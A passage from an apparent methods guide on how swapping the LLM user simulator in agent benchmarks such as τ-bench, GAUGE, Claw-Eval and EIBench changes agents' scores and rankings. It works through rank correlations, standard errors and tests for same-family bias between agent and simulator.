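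*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench to Japanese and ran each task three times, with GLM-5.2 playing the customer. For every failed trial, GPT-5.6 Sol received the customer's instruction, the agent's policy, the scoring criteria and the transcript, and had to name one main cause and quote evidence for it. It could name the simulator only if the simulator's behaviour had directly caused the failure, and the agent only if the agent would also have failed in a properly working setup.

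When GLM-5.2 also served as the agent, 63 of the 342 retail trials failed. The judge attributed 36 of these failures to the simulator, 23 to the agent and 4 to the evaluation itself. It attributed a smaller share of failures to the simulator in the airline domain (5 of 16) and in telecom (2 of 6).

In most of the failures blamed on the simulator, the customer ended the conversation before the task was finished, which is a form of goal deviation. The rule about when to stop appears only in the general guideline for simulators, which Yano and colleagues had translated into Japanese. They suspected that GLM-5.2 followed the guideline less closely in Japanese, so they switched to an English version and told the simulator to keep talking in Japanese. They then repeated the retail trials with five agents.

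| Agent | Passes, Japanese guideline | Passes, English guideline | Simulator-caused failures, Japanese | Simulator-caused failures, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 305 | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 299 | 16 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 259 | 258 | 15 | 8 |
| gemma-4-31b | 249 | 271 | 37 | 19 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 234 | 260 | 21 | 10 |

Across the five agents, simulator-caused failures fell by 68 and passes rose by 81. The rise in passes is better evidence than the judge's labels alone, because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not help decide which trials passed. It suggests that the simulator did cause most of the failures blamed on it. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the pass rate rose from 81.6% to 89.2%, though neither the agent nor the model playing the user changed.

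Other leaderboards could copy this procedure, in which the operator looks for a likely cause in the transcripts, changes only that, and checks whether the scores move. In a second comparison from the same study, many agents scored higher on telecom in another Japanese version of the benchmark. Its prompts told the agent to ask the user to operate the phone and told the simulator to call its tools instead of describing what it was doing. Yano and colleagues think these additions explain the higher scores. They may well be right, but because both were made at once, we can't tell which one helped.

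The table also shows that one simulator's mistakes can cause more failures for some agents than for others. With the Japanese guideline, the judge blamed the customer simulated by GLM-5.2 for 15 of gpt-oss-120b's failures and 37 of gemma-4-31b's. Agents may differ in how often they provoke a simulator's mistakes or in how well they recover from them. If the judge's labels are right, simulator mistakes are one source of the agent–simulator interaction.

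An audit of failures can't find cases where an agent passed because of the simulator. Yano and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol review conversations regardless of the result. With GLM-5.2 in both roles, the judge reported a simulator error in 62.8% of conversations and an error serious enough to affect the result in 23.9%. In the analysis of failures, the simulator caused a failure in only 5% of all trials. Undeserved passes may explain some of the difference. But the judge was also answering a different question, and it may have counted errors as serious that didn't change the result.

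Telecom is the clearest example of how simulators can score low on fidelity yet cause few task failures. Jain and Sandhu's simulators averaged a UFS of about 0.55 there, compared with around 0.8 in each of the other three domains. Yet the Japanese telecom trials produced almost no simulator-caused failures. The simulated customer has to act through the phone's tools, which probably prevents some of the errors that would ruin a task but doesn't stop the customer from giving a phone number too early. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different simulators and languages.

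Sometimes the score moves because the task is flawed. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks to be invalid because they were unsolvable or had no single correct answer. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't say which one to use, so the agent passes only if it chooses the card in the reference solution. If one simulator makes up a preference for that card and another doesn't, the score moves even though neither broke a clear instruction. Such tasks need to be fixed before anyone uses them to compare simulators.

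### An order for the diagnosis

You can save time by first checking for faults that are easy to find and can spoil a whole conversation, and leaving until last those that need careful reading and seldom affect the reward.

1. Look first for refusals and crashes. One airline customer has to claim compensation by lying about a cancelled flight, and a model trained to be honest might decline to play the part. If it refuses, the database stays as it was. The agent then fails any task that requires a change, but it may pass one where the right response is to do nothing. A refusal can therefore raise or lower the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. Count the missing trials too, because τ-bench's code drops those with persistent empty replies from the average.

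2. Next, find conversations that the simulator ended too early. Search for its stop marker and check whether the agent still had something to do. If early stops are common, try a clearer stopping rule before rejecting the simulator.

3. Then compare what the customer asked for and accepted with the private instruction. Conditional instructions deserve special attention. One of Kim and colleagues' customers was supposed to switch to another form of payment if the cost exceeded $100, and didn't.

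4. After that, check the customer's factual claims against the instruction and the tool log. In telecom, code can flag any message in which the customer reports an action without having called the tool for it.

5. Leave the timing of disclosures until last, since it rarely changes the reward. Compare the average number of turns, questions and tool calls under the two simulators. If the benchmark is meant to test whether agents gather information, a large drop is a problem even when the score hasn't moved.

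If two simulators look alike on all five points and the scores still differ, the cause is probably a choice the instructions leave open. Specifying that choice in the instructions and rerunning the tasks would show whether it caused the difference.

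## Testing whether the ranking of agents changes

If one simulator's mistakes make some agents lose more passes than others, as Yano and colleagues' audit suggests, replacing that simulator could change the order of the agents as well as their scores. The operator can test this by running the swap with every agent on the leaderboard, which produces a ranking for each simulator. The operator then needs to measure how much the two rankings differ, and check whether they differ more than two rankings made with the same simulator would.

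### From two rankings to a list of flips

Two standard statistics summarise how well a pair of rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's rank with one simulator and its rank with the other. It is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of agents instead. If C pairs are in the same order with both simulators and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

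τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because the share of pairs of agents that switched order is (1 − τ)/2. Both formulas apply only when no two agents have the same score, but statistics software has versions that allow for ties.

Yano and colleagues' retail results can serve as an example. They ran 342 trials per agent with the Japanese guidelines and another 342 with the English ones. They changed the simulator's prompt rather than its model, but the calculation is the same.

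| Agent | Passes, Japanese | Rank | Passes, English | Rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 1 | 299 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 2 | 305 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 259 | 3 | 258 | 5 | 2 |
| gemma-4-31b | 249 | 4 | 271 | 3 | 1 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 234 | 5 | 260 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. Three of the ten pairs of agents changed order, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. The ranking seems to have changed substantially, with a different agent in first place.

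The next step is to list the flipped pairs and compare each lead with its standard error. The formula for the gap between two pass rates, with n = 342, gives the figures below. (It overstates the noise between reruns of the same tasks a little, because it treats every task as equally hard.)

| Pair | Lead, Japanese (points) | In standard errors | Lead, English (points) | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
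| Qwen3.5-397B over GLM-5.2 | +3.5 | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b over gemma-4-31b | +2.9 | 0.9 | −3.8 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b over llm-jp-4.1-33b | +7.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Two agents have demonstrably changed places only if one leads by more than noise with the Japanese guideline and the other leads by more than noise with the English one. None of the three pairs meets this condition. For example, gpt-oss-120b is probably ahead of llm-jp-4.1-33b with the Japanese guideline, but the two are tied with the English one. The correlation of 0.60 and the change of leader could therefore have occurred without any true reversal.

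Changing the simulator can change the size of one agent's lead over another without changing their order. This kind of interaction needs a separate test, which divides the change in the lead by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the lead with each simulator. gpt-oss-120b's lead over llm-jp-4.1-33b changed by 7.9 points, with a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.3²) = 4.7 points. This change is 1.7 standard errors and the largest among ten pairs, so it is weak evidence of an interaction.

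The change in one agent's lead over another between two simulators is calculated from four scores, so detecting it takes twice as many runs per score as detecting an equally large gap between two scores. If the noise between runs is 2.7 points, as in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, it takes about 10 runs of each agent with each simulator to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in the lead.

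Running the old simulator twice is also worthwhile, because some pairs of agents switch order even when nothing has changed. If q is the probability that a single run puts the better of two agents ahead, two independent runs order the pair differently with probability 2q(1 − q). When the true lead is one standard error, q is 0.84 and the pair switches order 27% of the time. This falls to 4% when the lead is two standard errors and rises to 50% when the agents are equally good. A new simulator has changed the ranking only to the extent that it makes more pairs switch order than a second run with the old one does.

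### Experiments in which the order held

Several research teams have tested the same agents with different user simulators and report that the scores changed but their conclusions didn't. The simplest of these experiments is in *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the user's requirements change. In one scenario, a beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet that tracks stock. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, synchronisation between shops and demand forecasting, then asks for a timeline to finish it all in a couple of months. The agent should point out that this is now an enterprise-level software project, and it fails if it simply writes the timeline.

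Four agents went through the same 100 scenarios with each of three simulator models. In the paper's abbreviations, ANTH-O-4.6 is presumably Claude Opus 4.6, and OAI and GDM stand for models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Agent | Pass rate (%), GDM-3-Flash as user | OAI-5.4-mini as user | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTH-O-4.6 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| OAI-5.5 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 33 | 33 |
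| GDM-3.1-Pro | 31 | 30 | 29 |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, so both rank correlations are 1. No agent's score changes by more than 4 points. The largest agent–simulator interaction is 1.3 points, while the agents' averages differ by up to 13 points.

Still, the identical order is partly luck. With 100 scenarios, the single-run formula gives a standard error of 6 to 7 points for a lead, and OAI-5.5 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only 4, 3 and 1 points. The experiment is good evidence that these simulators don't produce large interactions, but it is too small to show whether a 3-point lead would hold with a different simulator.

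The simulator's design probably explains much of this stability. In TurnFlow, a language model first reads the agent's reply and notes, for example, which questions the agent asked. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, such as supplying a fact or correcting the agent, and a language model puts the decision into words. Swapping the model can change how the simulator reads a reply and phrases the next message, but the rules stay the same.

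Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which the same model played the user from a prompt alone and decided what to disclose. Only 3 of 40 conversations presented the intended test faithfully, compared with 35 of 40 with the rules in place. A τ-bench simulator is closer to the prompt-only version, so we can't assume that shifts on τ-bench will be as small as 4 points. Most of the swaps described earlier produced larger ones.

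*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a framework from PayPal that doesn't need a real database. Language models play the user, imitate the tools, track what the database would contain and judge whether the agent reached the goal. Each agent attempts each of 51 shopping and account-management scenarios ten times.

The original setting used GPT-5 for all these supporting roles. Setting (a) changed only the judge, to Gemini-2.5-Pro. Setting (b) used Gemini-2.5-Pro for all the supporting roles.

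| Agent | Goals completed (%), original | Setting (a) | Setting (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The agents again rank in the same order throughout. The comparison between (a) and (b) is the closest to a simulator swap, because the judge stays the same. But the simulated tools and the state tracker change along with the simulated user, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the user. The agents' scores rise by 4.8 to 10.8 points between (a) and (b). The smallest and largest rises differ by 1.6 standard errors, so the variation between agents may be due to chance.

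Chuang and colleagues' main result, that fine-tuning improved the small Qwen model, holds in all three settings. The fine-tuned version beats the original by 11.7, 18.1 and 15.4 points, more than 4 standard errors each time.

The comparison between the fine-tuned Qwen model and Gemini-2.5-Pro is less stable, even though their order never changes. In the original setting the Qwen model leads by 1.3 points, or half a standard error, so the two are effectively tied. In setting (b) it leads by 9.4 points, or 3.5 standard errors. Changing the simulator and judge can turn a tie into a clear win while both rank correlations stay at exactly 1. An operator would have to check the size of the leads as well as the order to notice this.

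Phan and colleagues also trained one agent in conversation with MIMESIS, the simulator they had built to imitate real people's habits, and another with GPT-5.5. They then tested both agents with nine simulators that had not been used to train either one. Across eight environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine.

The nine results are reassuring, but they aren't independent, because they all come from the same two trained agents. If one training run happened to turn out well, that agent could have an advantage with every simulator. The results show that the choice of test simulator doesn't decide which of these two agents wins. Showing that the method itself is better would require repeating the training.

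Scores in the same study depend heavily on the simulator. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent passed 82 to 84% of its τ-bench conversations when any of three frontier models played the user, but only about 48% with two small Qwen models that had no special training for the role. The comparison between training methods can therefore stay stable even when scores differ by more than 30 points between simulators.

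### What the GAUGE correlations compare

The largest experiment of this kind is in *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026). The researchers, who work at Amazon, tested whether a company can choose between agents by having a language model judge the transcripts. They ran 25 agents (13 models, nearly all at two temperatures) on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. Their main judge, Opus 4.8, ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the task reward did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

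They ran all 25 agents again on 114 tasks each, with GPT-5.4 simulating the customer, and reported a correlation of 0.93. They concluded that the order of the agents holds when the simulator changes. If 0.93 were the correlation between the reward rankings with Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5.4, it would be the best available evidence on whether changing the simulator changes the ranking.

The 0.93 appears to be the correlation between the judge's ranking and the reward's ranking when GPT-5.4 plays the customer. The paper compares it with "0.94 under Sonnet-4.5", which is the same correlation with Sonnet-4.5 as the customer. A correlation under a single simulator can only be between two rankings made with that simulator, so 0.93 almost certainly doesn't compare rankings across simulators. The two numbers therefore show that the judge agrees with the reward about equally well whichever model plays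 the customer.

The judge's ranking of agents can correlate highly with the reward's under each simulator even if both rankings change between simulators. Suppose the judge and the reward both rank three agents A, B, C with one simulator and C, B, A with another. They agree perfectly in each case, although the ranking has reversed. A full reversal is implausible for agents whose rewards range from 28% to 87%, but smaller changes near the top would leave both correlations high. Bodhwani and colleagues don't give the correlation between the two reward rankings, though they could calculate it from the conversations they already have.

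In a smaller experiment in the same paper, changing the simulated customer from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4 lowered scores. On 216 matched retail conversations, an agent run in 12 configurations had an average reward of 0.32 with Sonnet 4.5 and 0.21 with GPT-5.4, a gap of 2.6 standard errors by the single-run formula. However, this experiment has a limitation as a test of ranking, explained below, which also affects much larger experiments.

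### When the leader changes

In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), which agent ranks first does depend on the simulator. The benchmark has 580 tasks in ten domains, from airlines to basketball. Each simulated user has an emotional state, such as anxiety or exasperation, which affects how they talk but not what they want. If the user ends the conversation out of dissatisfaction, the agent fails the task. The simulator can therefore affect the result more than in τ-bench, because one that ends conversations sooner can fail an agent that was on its way to a correct solution.

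Every agent attempted each task three times with each of two simulators. With Qwen3-235B simulating the user, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest average success rate, at 55.9%, followed by GLM-5.3 at 51.9% and Kimi-K2.7-Code at 49.3%. With GLM-5.2 simulating the user, GLM-5.3 came first, at 78.6%. GLM-5.3 belongs to the same model family as GLM-5.2, and whether this affected the result needs a separate test.

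With the first simulator, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads by 4.0 points over 1,740 trials per agent. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is 1.7 points, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors, or slightly more if we account for differences in task difficulty. For this fixed set of tasks, the lead probably isn't just luck. With GLM-5.2 as the simulated user, scores are near 79%, where there is slightly less noise, and GLM-5.3 would need a lead of about 2.8 points to reach 2 standard errors. GLM-5.3's first place alone therefore doesn't prove that the two agents really changed places.

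DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's lead over GLM-5.3 also depends on how the benchmark counts success. With Qwen3-235B as the user, the lead shrinks to half a percentage point (32.2% against 31.7%) if an agent has to succeed in all three trials of a task (pass^3). By that measure, GLM-5.3 is ahead in six of the ten domains. The two agents are close enough that changing the metric, task mix or simulator can change which comes first.

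The order is steadier further down the leaderboard. The table below gives pass^3 for GLM-5.3, three small Qwen models and the fine-tuned versions of those three, which Singh and colleagues call Tracer-High.

| Agent | pass^3 (%), Qwen3-235B as user | pass^3 (%), GLM-5.2 as user |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 31.7 | 66.5 |
| Tracer-High-8B | 19.8 | 37.5 |
| Tracer-High-4B | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| Tracer-High-1.7B | 10.4 | 19.4 |
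| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Only one of the 21 pairs of agents changes order, which gives ρ = 0.96 and τ = 0.90. Tracer-High-1.7B leads Qwen3-8B by 2.0 points with the first simulator and trails it by 3.2 points with the second. With 580 tasks, these gaps are 1.2 and 1.3 standard errors, so the change could easily be noise. The high correlation is unsurprising, since the seven agents were chosen for this comparison to include the smallest models and one of the strongest, and their scores are mostly far apart.

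Singh and colleagues say their main findings hold with both simulators, and they have strong evidence of this for the effect of training. Fine-tuning raised the small models' average success by 14 to 20 points with Qwen3-235B as the user and by 17 to 25 points with GLM-5.2, which is many times larger than the noise. They collected the training conversations with Qwen3-235B as the user, so the gains with GLM-5.2 also show that the small models hadn't just learned to deal with one simulator.

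They also find that agents succeed much less consistently than their average scores suggest. This holds with both user models below, but the size of the gap changes. With Qwen3-235B as the user, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pass^3 is 24 points below its average success rate. With GLM-5.2 as the user, GLM-5.3's pass^3 is 12 points below its average.

The claim that frontier agents remain fragile depends even more on the simulator. GLM-5.3 succeeds in all three trials on 45.7% of the retail tasks when Qwen3-235B simulates the user and on 94.3% when GLM-5.2 does, so retail looks either hard or nearly solved depending on the simulator. Telecom is the hardest domain for GLM-5.3 with Qwen3-235B as the user, at 2.9%, and is still hard with GLM-5.2, at 40.0%.

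### Why close agents need their own test

Most of the comparisons that hold after the user simulator is swapped involve large gaps. Fine-tuning a small model typically adds more than ten points, and a shift of a few points in the interaction between agent and simulator can't cancel that gain. People choosing an agent from a leaderboard usually compare the top few entries, where the gaps are smaller. A swap can therefore leave a study's broad conclusions intact and still change which agent ranks first.

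A rank correlation over the whole leaderboard mostly reflects the large gaps between agents. If two simulators rank 25 agents identically except that the top five are in reverse order, only 10 of the 300 pairs flip, so Kendall's τ is 0.93 and Spearman's ρ is 0.985. Either figure would look like excellent agreement in a paper, although the simulators disagree about every pair among the top five.

GAUGE shows that the judge misorders agents mostly when their task rewards are close. Bodhwani and colleagues counted how often the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward. It did so in 2 of the 211 pairs at least 10 points apart (0.9%) and in 27 of the 87 closer pairs (31.0%). The judge's overall correlation was 0.94 despite these 29 misordered pairs.

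Close pairs make up 30% of all pairs in the study and 55% of pairs in the top half. When Bodhwani and colleagues looked only at the top 11 agents, the correlation between judge and reward fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the judge. With only 11 agents, a Spearman correlation below about 0.62 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The 31% measures how often a judge and the task reward disagree about the same conversations. The share of pairs that flip when the simulator changes could be higher or lower. The reason for the pattern still applies, because a second measurement with its own noise or bias will rarely reverse a 30-point lead but will often reverse a 3-point one.

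Noise in the task reward may account for many of the 27 close errors. Most agents' rewards have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the difference between two agents' rewards has a standard error of about 5. If two agents are truly 5 points apart, two independent runs with the same simulator would order them differently 27% of the time, which isn't far from 31%.

Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation, saying that different judges and other signals tend to flip different pairs. But elsewhere in the paper they say that averaging four judges doesn't help because the judges flip the same pairs. The 31% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 50%, because many of the pairs involve the same few models.

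Including some very weak agents can make a ranking look stable in the same way. Bodhwani and colleagues tested their 12 configurations of Sonnet 4.5 with an ordinary simulated customer and with a more varied set of six, including an impatient customer and a distracted one. The average reward fell from 0.47 with the ordinary customer to 0.27 with the varied set, but the two reward rankings still had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. This figure compares rewards directly, unlike the 0.93 for the 25 agents.

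But the researchers had deliberately broken four of the 12 configurations, for instance by cutting the agent's messages short. Those four would look worse with any customer. Two rankings that both put those four last but are otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.67 on average. Much of the 0.83 correlation could therefore come from separating broken agents from working ones, which is far easier than ranking the eight working agents.

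A leaderboard operator can avoid this problem by testing close agents separately. The first step is to use the existing scores to group agents whose leads are smaller than about two standard errors. The operator can then compute the correlation within each group as well as over the whole leaderboard, and publish the leads of the pairs that change order. A correlation doesn't mean much in a group of three or four agents, so there the operator has to rely on the leads.

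The best use of a limited budget depends on which part of the ranking the operator wants to test. Running 25 agents once on 114 tasks with a second simulator takes 2,850 conversations. The same number of conversations would cover five runs of each of the top five agents. Running all 25 once is better for testing whether the leaderboard's broad order depends on the simulator, while repeated runs of the top five are better for testing whether first place does. The repeated runs are only the better choice if the operator has equally many runs with the original simulator.

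Some pairs will remain unresolved even then, and it's better to list those agents as tied than to rank them by a difference the benchmark can't measure. Bodhwani and colleagues tried something similar with their judge and left pairs unranked when the gap was within the judge's own noise. The error rate on close pairs fell from 31% to about 15%, but the judge ranked fewer than half of those pairs.

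## Testing for an advantage when agent and simulator share a model family

When Singh and colleagues had GLM-5.2 play the user, GLM-5.3, an agent from the same developer's model line, ranked first. This may be a coincidence, but if agents generally do better with a simulator from their own family, the choice of simulator favours one developer's agents.

### Why a shared family could help or hurt

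Models from one developer have probably learned from similar data, so they may share wording and default assumptions. Suppose a simulated customer asks for "something similar" to a thermostat that is out of stock, and the simulator's instruction doesn't define "similar". If the customer and the agent both take "similar" to mean compatible with the same devices, the agent can find the right product without asking. A customer played by another developer's model might mean a similar price.

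Simulators may also retain some of their ordinary assistant behaviour while playing the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) finds that a pattern of internal model activity associated with the user's role weakens as a conversation goes on. A simulator that drifts back towards assistant behaviour would presumably become more like the agents from its own family, though this is speculation.

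An agent and a simulator from the same model family may also overlook the same errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks and found that the simulators pushed back less often than the people did when an interaction went wrong. If the simulator shares a blind spot with the agent, it will object to even fewer errors.

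If the simulator misses an error because it shares the agent's blind spot, the effect on the agent's score depends on the scoring method. When the score is based on the simulated user's satisfaction, or on a transcript review by a judge with the same blind spot, the error doesn't lower it. When code checks the database, the error still fails the task, and the agent has lost a chance to correct it. τ-bench checks the database, so an agent could score worse there with a copy of itself as the simulator than with a different model.

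### Measuring the advantage

A higher score with a simulator from the agent's own family doesn't by itself show a family advantage, because that simulator may be easier for every agent. Bodhwani and colleagues' Sonnet 4.5 agent, for example, did better with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with GPT-5.4, but Sonnet 4.5 may be an easier customer for other agents too. In *Rufus-Air*, four non-Claude agents all scored highest with Sonnet 5 as the customer, in all three domains.

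Comparing agents under one simulator can't establish a family advantage, because the agent related to the simulator may simply be the best. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), GPT-4o rated the assistant that ran on GPT-4o highest, but three other raters also put that assistant first.

A better estimate uses both comparisons at once. Let y_if be agent i's score with simulator f from its own family, and y_io its score with an outside simulator o. For other agents k,

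D_i = (y_if − y_io) − average over k of (y_kf − y_ko).

This is a difference in differences. The agent's general ability cancels within the first bracket, and the simulators' general effect on scores cancels between the two brackets, leaving only the agent–simulator interaction and noise.

The comparison agents should be unrelated to both simulators. If one of them belongs to the outside simulator's family, the swap removes any advantage it had from that match, which inflates D_i. Even with unrelated comparison agents, D_i includes every kind of interaction between agent and simulator, whether or not a shared family caused it, so it is worth calculating the same quantity for the unrelated agents to see how large it gets without a family tie.

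D_i can also be misleading when agents start from very different levels. GLM-5.3's pass^3 rose 34.8 points, from 31.7% with Qwen3-235B as the user to 66.5% with GLM-5.2. The six small Qwen-based agents in the same comparison rose 12.2 points on average, so D_i for GLM-5.3 is +22.6 points. But one of those six went from 1.2% to 4.0%, which more than tripled its success rate but added only 2.8 points.

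Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, allow for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, GLM-5.3 rose by 1.45 and the other six agents by an average of 1.08, so D is only +0.37. Qwen3-4B, which has no tie to GLM, rose by 1.56. Most of the 22.6 points therefore comes from differences in the agents' starting success rates. The same check is needed near the top of the scale, where a strong agent has little room to gain from a related simulator.

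All six of those agents also belong to the first simulator's family, so they are poor comparisons. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is unrelated to both simulators. Its average success rate started at 55.9% and ended below GLM-5.3's 78.6%, so it rose by less than 22.7 points, while GLM-5.3 rose by 26.7. D is therefore at least 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. GLM-5.3 seemed to gain more from the swap than its closest rival, but we can't tell from one pair of agents whether the shared family was the reason.

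### Claw-Eval's substitution test

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preference. The benchmark includes 38 professional consultations, in fields such as law and finance, in which the simulated user reveals what they need only when the agent asks. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the transcript. Ye and colleagues gave both roles to Gemini-3.1-Pro, then to GPT-5.4, and reran three agents. The table shows pass^3 in per cent, with same-family pairings in bold.

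| Agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as user and judge | GPT-5.4 as both | Gemini-3.1-Pro as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **68.4** | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5 | **47.4** | 55.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 65.8 | 34.2 | **57.9** |

When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude as the simulator, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13.1 points and the other two lost 25.0 on average, so D is +11.9. When Gemini replaced Claude, the Gemini agent lost 7.9 points and the other two lost 5.2 each, so D is −2.7. Sharing a family with the simulator apparently helps the GPT-5.4 agent and hurts the Gemini agent. D has the same signs in log-odds, at +0.51 and −0.11.

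Each of the 38 tasks is worth 2.6 points, so the Gemini result amounts to one task and the GPT-5.4 result to four or five. The single-run formula gives a standard error of about 14 points for both values of D. This is somewhat too high because every cell uses the same tasks, but neither result is distinguishable from zero.

The +11.9 also depends heavily on the Gemini agent's 31.6-point loss with GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The Claude agent lost 18.4 points, and D would be only +5.3 with the Claude agent as the only comparison. If agents generally did better with simulators from their own family, the Claude agent should have lost more than the Gemini agent, because only the Claude agent was switched away from a same-family simulator.

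Comparing the same-family cells with the others uses all nine cells in one estimate. Each agent and each simulator appears in one same-family cell and two others, so differences in agent ability and simulator difficulty cancel out. The same-family cells average 57.9% and the others 54.8%, an advantage of 3.1 points with a standard error of about 5.6. This is compatible with no effect or a large one in either direction.

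Ye and colleagues instead base their argument on the top-ranked agent. The Claude agent comes first in every column, and its lead over the runner-up is no larger with Claude as the simulated user and judge (2.6 points) than with GPT-5.4 (2.6) or Gemini (5.3). But the runner-up isn't always the same agent. The Claude agent's lead over the GPT-5.4 agent is 7.9 points with Claude or Gemini as user and judge and 2.6 with GPT-5.4, which is consistent with a same-family advantage. Its lead over the Gemini agent shows the opposite pattern, growing from 2.6 points with Claude as user and judge to 5.3 with Gemini. The experiment shows that the Claude agent doesn't need a Claude user and judge to come first, but not whether having them helps it.

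A more basic problem is that the simulated user and the judge changed together, and there is good evidence that judges favour their own model families. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, all four judges gave their largest preference advantage to responses from their own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5.

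Changing the judge can also change which agent ranks first. *ProactBench* (2026) rescored 50 fixed conversations with different judges. GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi-K2.6 was. The judge alone could therefore have produced a result like GPT-5.4's in Claw-Eval.

Ye and colleagues replaced both the simulator and the judge because rescoring old transcripts wouldn't show how a different user would have behaved. But the original judge could also score the new transcripts. If all three judges scored every transcript, the results would show the simulator's effect under each judge separately, without running any new conversations.

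### Changing the simulator while the judge stays

Chuang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to separating the roles of judge and user, because they replaced the GPT-5 judge with Gemini-2.5-Pro before replacing the GPT-5 user. The changes below are in percentage points, calculated from their goal completion rates.

| Agent | Judge changes from GPT-5 to Gemini | Simulator changes from GPT-5 to Gemini |
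|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | −10.0 | +10.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | −10.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | −9.5 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | −11.9 | +10.8 |

The Gemini judge was about equally strict with all the agents. The Gemini agent didn't gain from it, and the GPT-5 agent's score fell no more than the Qwen agents' scores did when GPT-5 was no longer the judge.

The results in the simulator column are the opposite of what a same-family advantage predicts. When the simulated user changed from GPT-5 to Gemini, the Gemini agent gained the least, 3.8 points less than the average of the two Qwen agents, while the GPT-5 agent gained 2.2 points more than that average. With ten trials of 51 scenarios per cell, these differences are only 1.1 and 0.7 standard errors. In log-odds, the GPT-5 agent's extra gain is nearly 2 standard errors, because it started from a higher score. This is weak evidence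 that the GPT-5 agent did worse with GPT-5 as the user, and the change of user may not be the cause, since the simulated tools and the state tracker changed at the same time.

The experiment doesn't rule out a bias from having one model family generate and evaluate everything, although Chuang and colleagues conclude that it does. For the Gemini agent, a 3-point advantage from a related simulator would still fit the data, and that is more than enough to determine which of two near-equal agents ranks higher.

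Chen and colleagues' *TurnFlow* reports the smallest estimate, with same-family pairings averaging only 0.3 points more than the others. However, in that study fixed rules, rather than the simulator model, decide what the user does next.

### When the simulator also produces the score

The clearest sign of favouritism is in *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without a separate judge. It tests how well agents manage a user's emotions, for instance by comforting them or by refusing a request without making them angrier. After each reply, the simulator updates one number for the user's negative emotion and another for their relationship with the agent. The final score is 0 if the user ends up where they started, 100 if they reach the scenario's target and −100 if the interaction breaks down completely.

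Fifteen agents went through 213 scenarios with each of two simulators. Each simulator's own model did much better with itself as the user.

| Agent | Score (rank), Qwen3-Max as user | Score (rank), DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +20.6 (3rd) | +14.8 (11th) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.4 (10th) | +23.3 (2nd) |
| Average of the other 13 | +13.0 | +14.3 |

D is 7.1 points for Qwen3-Max and 7.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But MiniMax-M2.5, which belongs to neither family, scored 9.2 points higher when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Qwen3-Max as the simulator. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rise of 8.9, so a shift of this size can happen even when the agent and simulator come from different families.

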